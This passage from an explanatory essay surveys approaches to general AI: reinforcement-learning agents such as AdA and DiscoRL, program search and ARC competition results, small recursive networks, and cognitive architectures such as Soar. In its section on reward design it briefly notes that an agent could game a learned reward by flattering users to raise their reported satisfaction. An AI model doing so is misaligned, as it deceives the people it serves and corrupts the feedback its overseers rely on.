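Others have used trial and error to train agents that pick up new tasks quickly. The best-known early example is the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA learned in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world where a program can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks by combining landscapes, objects, goals and rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The program can hide some of the rules, so the agent has to experiment.

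Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory of the earlier trials. During training it got up to six trials per task, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights so that it earned more reward across them. Exploring first and using the findings later often earns the most. An automatic curriculum helped by choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time.

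To test AdA, the researchers froze its weights and gave it unseen tasks written by hand. It could find a solution within seconds or minutes and then improve on it. It adapted about as quickly as trained human players.

However, the test tasks combined familiar parts in new ways, using the same simulated world, kinds of object and language for goals and rules. The results therefore show only that AdA could adapt within a very large family of tasks. AdA also had far more practice than any player. Its first four billion training steps, which it took with the help of a smaller, already trained agent, alone amount to about 17 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. By Chollet's measure, AdA already had a great deal of built-in knowledge when it adapted so quickly.

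### DiscoRL, a learning rule found by machine

AdA learned how to adapt, but people had designed the rule that changed its weights during training. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, for which a machine found such a rule. Its agents make predictions, as the agent in the two rooms predicts its return, but the researchers don't specify in advance what the predictions should mean. A second network takes in what an agent did, predicted and received, and outputs targets for its behavior and predictions. The researchers ran many agents in many environments and adjusted the second network so that agents following its targets earned more reward.

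The resulting predictions went beyond known ones. Oh and colleagues found that some were about large upcoming rewards and others were about how uncertain the agent would be about its next moves.

The version called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari video games, more than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On this scale random play scores 0 and a human tester 1, and the score is an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the results. The machine had found the rule using these same Atari games, so results on other games are more informative. The rule also worked well on ProcGen, a set of generated arcade-style games, on the survival game Crafter and on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game from the 1980s. Another version, Disco103, was found using a more varied set of environments and did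 better still.

These tests were farther from the original games than AdA's were from its training tasks, but the transfer was different because each new agent still had to learn its game from scratch. The knowledge that carried over was about how to learn. All the tests were also games with a score, the setting where reinforcement learning has always done best.

By 2026, some of the most capable agents of AdA's type were language models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, adapted to unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, though unlike AdA it was first trained on human text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely its practice tasks resembled the test games.

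### Ineffable Intelligence, Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. It raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*. Silver compared the breakthrough he hopes for with Darwin's. In June 2026 Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026).

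Ineffable Intelligence gave six new hires the title of cofounder in September, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. One is Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, whose last author was Silver. That paper and AlphaZero, both from Google DeepMind, are good evidence that the team can build strong learners, but they don't show that it can do so without human knowledge in areas other than games.

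Keen Technologies, in Dallas, is a smaller bet. John Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, founded it to build AGI and announced in 2022 that it had raised $20 million. Its backers include Tobi Lütke, who heads the online shopping company Shopify, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*.

Carmack presented some of Keen's work at a conference in Edmonton in May 2025. His team had pointed a camera at the screen of a real Atari console and used a machine to move the joystick. An ordinary simulator pauses until the agent chooses its next move, but the console keeps running, and Carmack said that many standard algorithms failed when he added a delay of a few frames. Good results in a simulator may therefore not carry over to real hardware, though playing Atari games on a real console is still far from AGI.

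Sutton worked at Keen from September 2023 until July 2026, when he and Khurram Javed, another former student of his, left to start Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Sutton praised Keen but said they wanted to follow "a slightly different path". He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed has said that this would be impossible with today's memory chips, but that better hardware and algorithms could allow it in five to ten years.

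### Where the rewards would come from

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning failed to move from games to open-ended problems because most of life, unlike chess, has no result that everyone agrees on. They reply that an agent can measure many things in the world, such as exam results, energy use, profits and heart rates. They propose a second network that combines these signals into a reward to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, it might reward some mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the mixture.

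This would fix some mistakes. If the agent kept urging a user with a sore knee to walk more, the user would complain and steps would soon count for less. It would work less well when harm is slow, hidden or hard to reverse. An agent can also raise a user's reported satisfaction through flattery. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a climate agent according to carbon dioxide levels, but no single experiment would change the global level enough to measure. The agent would need a substitute measure that people trust and that a single experiment can noticeably change.

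They say people could correct a bad reward before it does great damage, as people do when they see colleagues gaming a target, but they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". I'm more optimistic about their scheme for an assistant that gives advice than for an agent that acts on its own for years, because a person can ignore bad advice.

### Whether it would take too long

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. An AI learning from drug trials or year-long fitness programs would have to wait much longer for results. Silver and Sutton see this delay as a possible safety benefit, since it may slow down an AI that is improving itself. But it would also slow down their plan to replace human data with experience.

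In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, two partners at the investment firm, which led Ineffable's first funding round, pressed Sutton and Javed on this. Sonya Huang said she had learned her knowledge skills from teachers in school. Sutton answered that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, and that even there nobody tells pupils how to move their muscles. He added that squirrels manage without school, and Huang replied that squirrels can't prove theorems.

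The squirrel example doesn't settle much, since the question is how to get human-level abilities, including proving theorems. Sutton's better reply is that he doesn't object to prior knowledge. He expects people to copy experienced robots rather than train each new one from scratch, and Javed wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. Javed even said that developers can pretrain models as much as they like, and that the big disagreement is about models that stop learning afterward. This makes the position much easier to defend, but also less of an alternative to language models.

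Practice in simulators would also save time, and Huang pointed out that self-driving car companies have used simulators successfully. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and repair them whenever they failed to match real roads. He thinks agents should instead learn their own simulators and correct them from experience, as Dreamer 4 partly does.

### What reasoning models have already changed

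Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as an early sign of the era they predict, so reasoning models fit their theory. But these models also suggest that a network can start with human text, switch to reinforcement learning and go beyond what people know. The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 appear to have done this.

In June, Sutton argued that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it can imitate but can't evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This claim did not hold up for long for language models in general. It is more plausible for models that have only learned to imitate, because practice with a proof checker gives a model a kind of feedback that text lacks.

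Sutton has a stronger argument about problems where nobody can write down the rules. He told Sequoia that in mathematics and board games, people already know what each move does. He also said that the field had no examples of an agent that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. That is too strong, because MuZero, which Silver helped create, learned its own model of chess and Go and planned with it, and LeWorldModel does something similar for pushing blocks. Sutton half admitted the overstatement at the time, and Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from concepts the agent discovered itself. OaK's first step is supposed to supply those concepts. Sequoia Capital's interview gives only a rough outline of the method, in which the network would repeatedly generate random features and keep the useful ones.

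## The case for searching over programs and adapting to each problem

Sutton's agents would build up their concepts over years, but François Chollet cares more about the first few minutes that a system spends on a new problem. He regards a language model mainly as a large store of ready-made solutions, which it can retrieve and blend when a problem resembles its training data. He argues that when a problem is truly new, the system has to assemble a new solution on the spot from parts it already has, and he thinks that solution should usually be a program.

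In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a laboratory to pursue this idea. They want to build AGI that can invent things and learns as efficiently as people do, and then use it to speed up science. The name comes from the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning), and Ndea's method would combine both kinds of thinking. A neural network would predict which programs are promising, and a search would build and run them.

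Chollet wants to search for programs because the usual way of training networks works badly on them. A small change to a network's weights changes its answers only slightly, so developers can tell which changes help, but changing one operation in a working program usually produces nonsense. The advantage of programs is that they can be exact. A short program can add numbers of any length, whereas GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong.

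### A search small enough to do by hand

Suppose a solver has four operations. "Mirror" flips a grid left to right, "turn" rotates it a quarter turn clockwise, "drop" lets every colored cell fall to the bottom of its column, and "crop" cuts the grid down to the smallest rectangle that holds all the colored cells. It gets this puzzle, in the same notation as before:

```
Example 1      Example 2      Test

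0 0 3          0 4 0          7 0 0
0 0 5          6 0 0          0 0 0
0 0 0          0 0 0          0 8 0

becomes        becomes        becomes

0 0 0          0 0 0          ?
0 0 0          0 0 0
0 5 3          0 6 4
```

The solver first tries the four one-operation programs. "Turn" reproduces the first output, but in the second example it leaves the 6 in the top row and the 4 in the middle row. The other three don't fit the first example.

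Of the 16 programs with two operations, only "turn, then drop" fits both examples. The order matters, since "drop, then turn" would give the first example a bottom row of 5 3 0. On the test grid, "turn, then drop" gives a bottom row of 8 0 7.

Longer programs also fit the examples. "Turn, drop, drop" does the same thing, and in a richer language a program could store the two outputs and return a black grid for any other input. The solver keeps the shortest program that fits because a shorter program has less room for memorized answers. This doesn't always work, since the simplest rule that fits can still fail on the test, as "true if above zero" did.

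A puzzle's author can reduce this risk by choosing examples carefully. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a generator of artificial ARC puzzles that rejects any puzzle whose examples fail to rule out a list of similar rules. It also runs 12 shortcut solvers, including one that copies the output of an example, and rejects the puzzle if any of them solves it.

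### How fast the search grows

A language with b operations has b^L programs of length L. The table assumes a language with 100 operations and a guide that uses the examples to narrow each choice to five.

| Program length | All candidates | With the guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 3,125 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 9.8 million |

A computer that tests a million programs per second would take almost three hours to test all programs of length five and about three million years to test all those of length ten. With the guide, the search at length ten takes about ten seconds.

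The guide can also be wrong. If its five suggestions at each step include the right operation 90% of the time, the search can find the right ten-step program in only about 35% of cases. A solver should therefore try the most likely programs first and widen the search if they fail.

Many candidate programs are also redundant. Nguyen and Trinh generated 89,600 structurally distinct programs and found that nearly two fifths behaved just like an earlier one, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same. Skipping duplicates saves time, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially.

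A language model is convenient for guiding a search over programs because it has been trained on a great deal of code. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He scored about 50% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a similar division of labor for studying people's answers to ARC puzzles. A language model proposes small edits to the correct program for a puzzle that represent plausible mistakes, and the researchers run each edited program to see what it produces.

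### A library that grows

A solver can also shorten the search by adding operations to its language. Suppose a program has nine operations, which form three chunks of three. Searching for it from scratch means considering up to 10¹⁸ candidates. If the solver has already encountered those chunks and stored each one as a single operation, the same program has length three, and there are only about 1.1 million candidates of that length.

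DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds such a library by repeating a cycle. It first uses a neural network to guide a search for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then looks for fragments that recur across those programs. A fragment becomes a new operation if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library. This test matters because each extra operation gives the search one more choice at every step.

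Finally, DreamCoder trains its guide on the tasks it has solved and on "dreams". It makes a dream by writing a random program from the current library and running it to produce a new task with a known solution. A better guide helps DreamCoder find longer programs in the next cycle, and these yield new fragments. Starting from basic arithmetic and list operations, DreamCoder built operations on vectors and used them to express laws of physics.

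DreamCoder still had help finding its concepts, because the researchers supplied the starting language and a set of related tasks that began with easy ones. Its programs were also short compared with ordinary software. A newer solver inspired by DreamCoder has a language model write the programs and keeps successful ones as starting points for later puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that this solver scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 per task, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

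### From brute force to test-time training

The first ARC competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Johan Sokrates Wind won with a score of about 20%, using a system that contained no neural network. He studied the public puzzles, wrote more than a hundred grid operations by hand and had a fast program try short chains of them.

Most of the intelligence in that system came from Wind, just as most of the intelligence in the 1960s program ANALOGY came from its programmer. The result also exposed a weakness in ARC-AGI-1, because a high score could come partly from computing power and a well-chosen list of operations. Chollet and colleagues later found that the 2020 teams had between them solved 49% of the hidden tasks, all using some form of brute-force search.

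Progress then slowed until 2024, when the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the competition (ARC Prize, 2024). MindsAI scored 55.5% but could not win because it kept its method private, so first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Both teams relied on test-time training, in which the solver trains a network further on the puzzle at hand.

Suppose a puzzle has three examples. The solver hides each one in turn and trains the network to predict its output from the other two, which gives three practice puzzles. It can rotate and mirror all the grids together in eight ways and swap the nine colors other than black in 362,880 ways, for a total of about 8.7 million versions. Rotating a puzzle in which cells fall downward by 90 degrees gives an equally good puzzle in which they fall sideways. After brief training on some of these versions, the network predicts the output for the real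 test grid. The solver then restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

The rotated and recolored versions add no information about the puzzle's rule. They work because people know that ARC rules usually still make sense after a rotation or a change of colors. The same trick would be useless for reading text. The ARChitects had also trained their language model on ARC-style puzzles beforehand. At test time they explored likely answers cell by cell, dropped any whose probability fell below a cutoff, and ranked the rest by their probability across several rotated and mirrored views.

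Here the network adapts until it can produce the right grid, without having to express the rule as a program. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2024. They trained two networks of the same kind on the same puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to output grids directly, and found that the two solved quite different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for counting and precise calculation, while direct prediction worked better where the pattern was fuzzy. This fits Chollet's view that a general system needs both.

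Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane, who won third prize for papers that year, tried something in between. One part of their network compresses a puzzle's examples into a list of numbers that represents the rule, and another part applies that rule to a grid. At test time, the solver keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the list until it fits the examples as well as possible. Because the list can change gradually, the solver can calculate which direction to search in, which it can't do with an ordinary program.

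### What practice on artificial puzzles adds

The 2025 competition used the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best of its 1,455 teams, NVARC from Nvidia, scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). NVARC followed the ARChitects' design, using a network of at most four billion parameters. The team trained the network on 3.26 million examples, made by altering a large collection of artificial puzzles, and then trained it again on each test puzzle.

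NVARC's entry used task-specific training, and Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that the training tasks have to closely resemble the real ones. They continued training NVARC's released network on 1,920 real ARC tasks, and its average score on hidden tasks rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. Running the new network more efficiently on the contest's hardware raised the score to 33.06%. They also tried adding up to 95,993 artificial puzzles built from 12,000 rules, but no version trained on artificial puzzles beat the one trained on real tasks alone.

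Those artificial puzzles looked different from real ones. Their grids were about twice as large, they always contained six colors, and the output had the same shape as the input in 10% of them, versus 70% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. But if the network had been learning to find rules in general, 12,000 new rules should have helped at least a little. The network seems to have gained mainly from puzzles that resembled the test.

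In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a much cheaper solver with no neural network. It looks for the programs that compress the examples best, using an evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern detectors, and keeps a weighted set of answers rather than only the best one. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, which cost $0.000035. That score is far better than one might expect from a method many people consider obsolete.

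Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the two kinds of system work better together. They may well be right, but the score is only 2.6 points above the average that Nguyen and Trinh got from NVARC's released network. Scores in their repeated runs of identical setups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so some of the gain could be luck. Stronger evidence for AlexNot is that another version of it rediscovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from noisy measurements, so the same kind of search can work outside ARC once people adapt it to the new field.

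### Write, test, revise

Outside the contest, teams could pay to use the strongest language models. The main advance there in 2025 was the refinement loop, as ARC Prize (2025) called it. A model proposes a solution, software tests it on the examples, and the model gets the errors back and tries again. Greenblatt's method mostly generated many separate programs and selected the best, whereas a refinement loop also uses failed attempts to guide the next one.

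If a program gets 90% of the cells in one example right, the model can look at the other 10% and change only the part that caused the errors. Programs can also be written in plain English instead of code. Jeremy Berman had the model Grok 4 write and revise rules in English, and he scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English can express vague ideas such as "the odd one out" more easily than Python, but a model then has to apply the rule, and it may make mistakes that a computer running code would not.

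In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq wrapped a loop of this kind around GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for under $8 per task. That was about 15 points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Another system, SOAR, trains a language model on the record of its own searches so that it guides them better. Open models trained this way reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made programming language, according to ARC Prize.

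These systems support Chollet's claim that searching and checking help with new problems. They also weaken the case for program search as an alternative to language models, because in most of them a language model writes the programs. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet guessed that it was searching through chains of thought, which he regarded as natural-language programs. OpenAI staff described o3 as simply a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Both descriptions may be partly right, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to search. If so, the dispute is mostly about whether to build the search by hand or let training produce it.

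### The 2026 winners

Teams beat ARC-AGI-2 in its last year as a contest. To win the grand prize, a team had to take first place and reach 85% on the hidden tasks (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). Entries ran without internet access, so they could not use GPT or Claude, and winners had to publish their code. Each entry had twelve hours to solve 240 tasks on four modest Nvidia L4 processors.

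*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's 24.03%, and the research company Tufa Labs came second. Chen developed her system with help from Simon Frieder and his Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna. The system used open-source AI, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The release refers readers to a paper and published code for the method.

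Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not describe either winning system in any detail. Nguyen and Trinh, whose own entry scored 56.67%, say more about what helped under the contest's limits, though the winning systems may have worked quite differently.

Nguyen and Trinh's main problem was time. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, could write about 62,000 tokens per test grid, which was enough for one long attempt but not two. Answers it was forced to give when it ran out of tokens were rarely right, so they started a long first attempt on every grid before any second attempt. After each answer, they had the model write a Python program for the rule and ran it on the examples. If the program reproduced the examples, its output for the test grid was very often right, so it made a good second answer.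 They had also trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of the better procedure.

Nguyen and Trinh's best result came from a larger reasoning model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each of its layers contains 512 small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. They removed the experts that mattered least, partly by checking which ones the model used on ARC training tasks, and kept 296 per layer. This freed enough memory for the model to work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, the reduced model scored 56.67%.

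In their tests, the network that NVARC had built for ARC reached only about 33%, while models made for general reasoning scored 44% and 57% on the same hardware. This suggests that better general models explain some of the contest's progress. The comparison is imperfect because the general models are much larger and may have been trained on similar puzzles.

Chen's score of 91.25% is strong evidence that a system running on modest hardware can infer new rules like those in ARC. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because entrants knew the format, had 1,000 public training tasks and spent months preparing for this test.

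Results from a second contest, on the games of ARC-AGI-3, give this case a little more support. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs and 11.86 points ahead of third place. The same two teams led both contests despite the very different formats, which shows that their methods, or at least their skills as developers, are useful for more than grid puzzles. No team reached the threshold for the games contest's $700,000 grand prize.

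### Programs that describe a game

Program search also works in games, where the program has to predict what each move will do. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes such a program while it plays. One function extracts a few important facts from the screen, such as the player's position and whether a door is open. Another predicts how an action will change those facts. For example, moving right should increase the player's column number by one unless there is a wall.

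After each move, the agent compares the program's prediction with what happened and corrects the program if they differ. Once the predictions are reliable, the agent can search through thousands of moves without making them. The program is a world model like LeCun's, but it is readable code that the agent builds in minutes from a single game.

On 25 public games the agent scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5 as its language model and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, for less than $20 per game. The surrounding software was the same, so the quality of the programs evidently depends heavily on the model that writes them. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first prize for papers in 2026, used code differently. According to Faisal, their system keeps a full record of what the model saw and did, and the model writes programs to search that record.

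### Small networks trained from scratch

A solver can also make progress without a language model. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. One part updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while another updates quickly and fills in details, an arrangement loosely inspired by the brain. HRM solved about 40% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks without ever training on ordinary text.

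ARC Prize tested what produced HRM's score in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary network of the same size changed the score by only about five points. The score depended much more on an outer loop that runs the whole network repeatedly so that it can improve its earlier answer.

The analysis also found that HRM needed little practice on other puzzles. When the researchers trained it only on the test puzzles' examples, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the test grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, not the examples. It can use the label only because it has already trained on that puzzle's examples. HRM is therefore a form of test-time training, and it must be trained again before it can attempt a new puzzle.

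Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the loop and dropped most of the rest in her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about seven million parameters and just two layers. Let x be the puzzle's input, y the current answer and z a set of working notes in the form of numbers. The same small network f does two jobs:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times
y ← f(y, z), once

The first line revises the notes using the question and the current answer, and the second revises the answer using the notes. TRM goes through this three times, for 21 passes through the network, and can repeat the whole process up to 16 times, for a maximum of 336 passes. Training penalizes wrong answers after each repeat, so the network learns to improve its current answer. Reusing the same weights gives TRM the depth of a much larger network.

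*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports experiments that suggest TRM relies less on reasoning than it seemed to. The model reached most of its final accuracy after the first repeat. Voting among answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points. Replacing the puzzle's label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero.

Others have since found that a small network needs neither HRM's design nor TRM's. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, from scratch in 90 minutes on a single gaming card. It trained on the public training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with a learned label for each puzzle. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, goes further and trains a new network on each puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids.

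The technology company Cognizant reported in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) that a transformer with 75 million parameters had solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one processor. Its developers designed it around the puzzles. It tracks each cell's row and column, trains on altered copies of the examples, predicts several cells at once and ranks its candidate answers at the end. They had originally wanted a network to score candidates for an evolutionary search. That worked less well than they had hoped, but the model they built to supply the candidates performed well by itself.

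All the scores in this table are for public tasks.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | 17% |

Every system does far worse on ARC-AGI-2, so these networks seem to be much better at applying simple rules than at combining several. An ensemble of eight Cognizant networks reached only 22%. Faisal mentions that a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, so small networks are still improving quickly.

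CompressARC's 20% may be the most interesting score in its column, though it is the lowest. The system did not train on other puzzles, so its result comes closest to showing what a learner can get from two or three examples. However, Liao and colleagues built a good deal of knowledge about grids, colors and symmetry into the network's design.

The small networks show that solving many ARC puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge. Chollet's test succeeds in keeping out most of what people learn from books, but a high score is little evidence of what else a system can do. TRM's method is fairly general, since it also worked well on hard Sudokus and mazes, but Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train a separate network for each kind of puzzle.

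## Systems modelled on the mind and the brain

The two-speed design of HRM, a small network, is loosely based on the brain, and ARC Prize found that it added little to HRM's score. Other researchers model their systems much more closely on people but disagree about what to copy. Soar reproduces the steps a person takes to decide what to do next. Active inference starts from a single quantity that brains may keep low, and the Thousand Brains Project imitates a circuit that recurs throughout the brain's outer layer.

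### How Soar makes a decision

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures shared by every agent built on it. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing it in the early 1980s. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that it rests on the hypothesis that a program can reproduce what the mind does without simulating neurons. According to the Soar website, the architecture should contain every basic capability that human thinking needs, including planning and all forms of learning. If it did, an agent would need only new knowledge to master a new task.

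Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach the kitchen, and two doors lead to an office and a dining room. Soar's working memory describes the situation in triples such as (robot, in, hall), a format that Laird sets out in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). The agent then repeats a cycle with five phases:

1. **Input.** Soar adds new information from the senses and from long-term memory.
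2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the situation fires. Some rules draw conclusions, some propose actions (which Soar calls operators), and others rate the proposals.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure uses the ratings to choose an operator.
4. **Application.** More rules carry out the operator by changing working memory or writing a command for the motors.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the command.

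The robot's rules propose both doors, but none ranks one door above the other, so Soar reaches an impasse. An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has chosen an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out.

Soar responds by opening a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse, where it runs the same cycle to simulate going through each door. The simulation shows that the dining room leads to the kitchen and the office doesn't, so Soar creates a preference for the dining room. This resolves the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate.

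Soar also learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces the new preference back to the facts it depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule, such as "if a neighboring room has a door to the goal, prefer that room". The rule leaves out facts that played no part in the reasoning, such as the color of the walls. The next time Soar faces a similar choice, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse.

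### What Soar has done, and what it lacks

In the 1990s, the largest Soar systems used thousands of rules to fly simulated aircraft for the American military. Rosie, a more recent Soar agent, has learned over 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, from a teacher's instructions. Soar's developers did not invent these tasks, but the results are not strong evidence that Soar can handle unfamiliar problems, because developers wrote the rules for flying the aircraft and Rosie's teacher explains the goal and legal moves of each game.

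Laird rates Soar on 15 capabilities of the human mind and finds eight present, five partly present and two missing. The missing two are common-sense knowledge and a sense of self. He admits that after 40 years of work, essential elements still seem to be missing. Above all, he misses an agent that can start from a little built-in knowledge and become capable at a broad range of tasks. Rosie needs close guidance to make much progress, and it can't form new abstract concepts by itself.

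Language models could supply the common sense. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot system in which a language model provides everyday knowledge and translates between English and Soar's symbols, though the project had done little to connect the model to Soar. In *CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent that makes recommendations consults a language model when it reaches an impasse. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write the Soar rules, for example for puzzles about measuring water with jugs. Laird, Wray and colleagues have proposed giving Soar a transformer as one of its memories, which would learn continuously from the agent's own experience.

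Cognitive architectures have also influenced the design of language-model agents. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) recommends that these agents run on a similar cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and executing actions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares such agents with Soar and with ACT-R, another old architecture, which researchers use mainly to model human behavior. Soar's treatment of impasses is still distinctive because it identifies what kind of knowledge is missing and can turn the solution into a permanent rule.

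The 2026 papers in Soar's *Publications* cover topics such as metacognition, formal verification and conflicting constraints. None of the titles mentions an outside test of general ability.

### Hyperon's shared graph

Ben Goertzel, whose book helped popularize the term AGI, leads work on OpenCog Hyperon. He doubts that any single practical method will be general, but he hopes that several can be general together if they share one memory, so that each can help when another gets stuck.

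*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes this memory, the Atomspace, as a metagraph. A link in an ordinary graph joins two items, but a link in a metagraph can also join several items or point to another link. For example, one link might record that Rex is a dog, and a second might point to the first to record that Ann doubts it.

Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are also pieces of the graph. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) presents them as rules that find a pattern and replace or extend it. For example, a rule could look for "x is a y" and "y is a z" and add "x is a z". If the graph contains "Rex is a dog" and "a dog is a mammal", the rule adds "Rex is a mammal". Since the rule is in the graph too, another program can inspect and rewrite it, so Hyperon could in principle improve how it reasons.

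Despite this flexibility, Hyperon needs good guidance on which inferences to make, much as program search does. In a graph of a million facts, a rule that combines two facts could apply to up to a trillion ordered pairs. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents Hyperon as one of several possible ways to put his theory into practice. The theory is much more developed than the evidence that Hyperon works, and the system doesn't appear to have a notable score on any well-known outside test.

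### Marcus's case for joining networks and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued since the 1990s that a general system needs both neural networks and symbols. Networks are good at learning from examples, while symbols can express a rule that holds for every value of a variable, including values that appeared in no example.

In 1998 Marcus described training a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who then saw 1111 would answer 1111, but the network tended to output 1110. Each output digit had its own weights, and the correct last digit had always been 0 in training, so the network never learned to copy a 1 there. The one-line program "output = input" does not make this mistake. Modern networks can avoid it because they use many of the same weights at every position, but GPT-3 had similar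 trouble with longer sums.

Marcus wants to keep neural networks but combine them with other methods. In a 2020 essay, *The Next Decade in AI*, he called for hybrids that combine learning with built-in knowledge, reasoning and explicit models of a situation. He counts AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a tree search, as a successful hybrid, along with AlphaFold and the geometry program AlphaGeometry. In 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated his view because they did better when they could run code.

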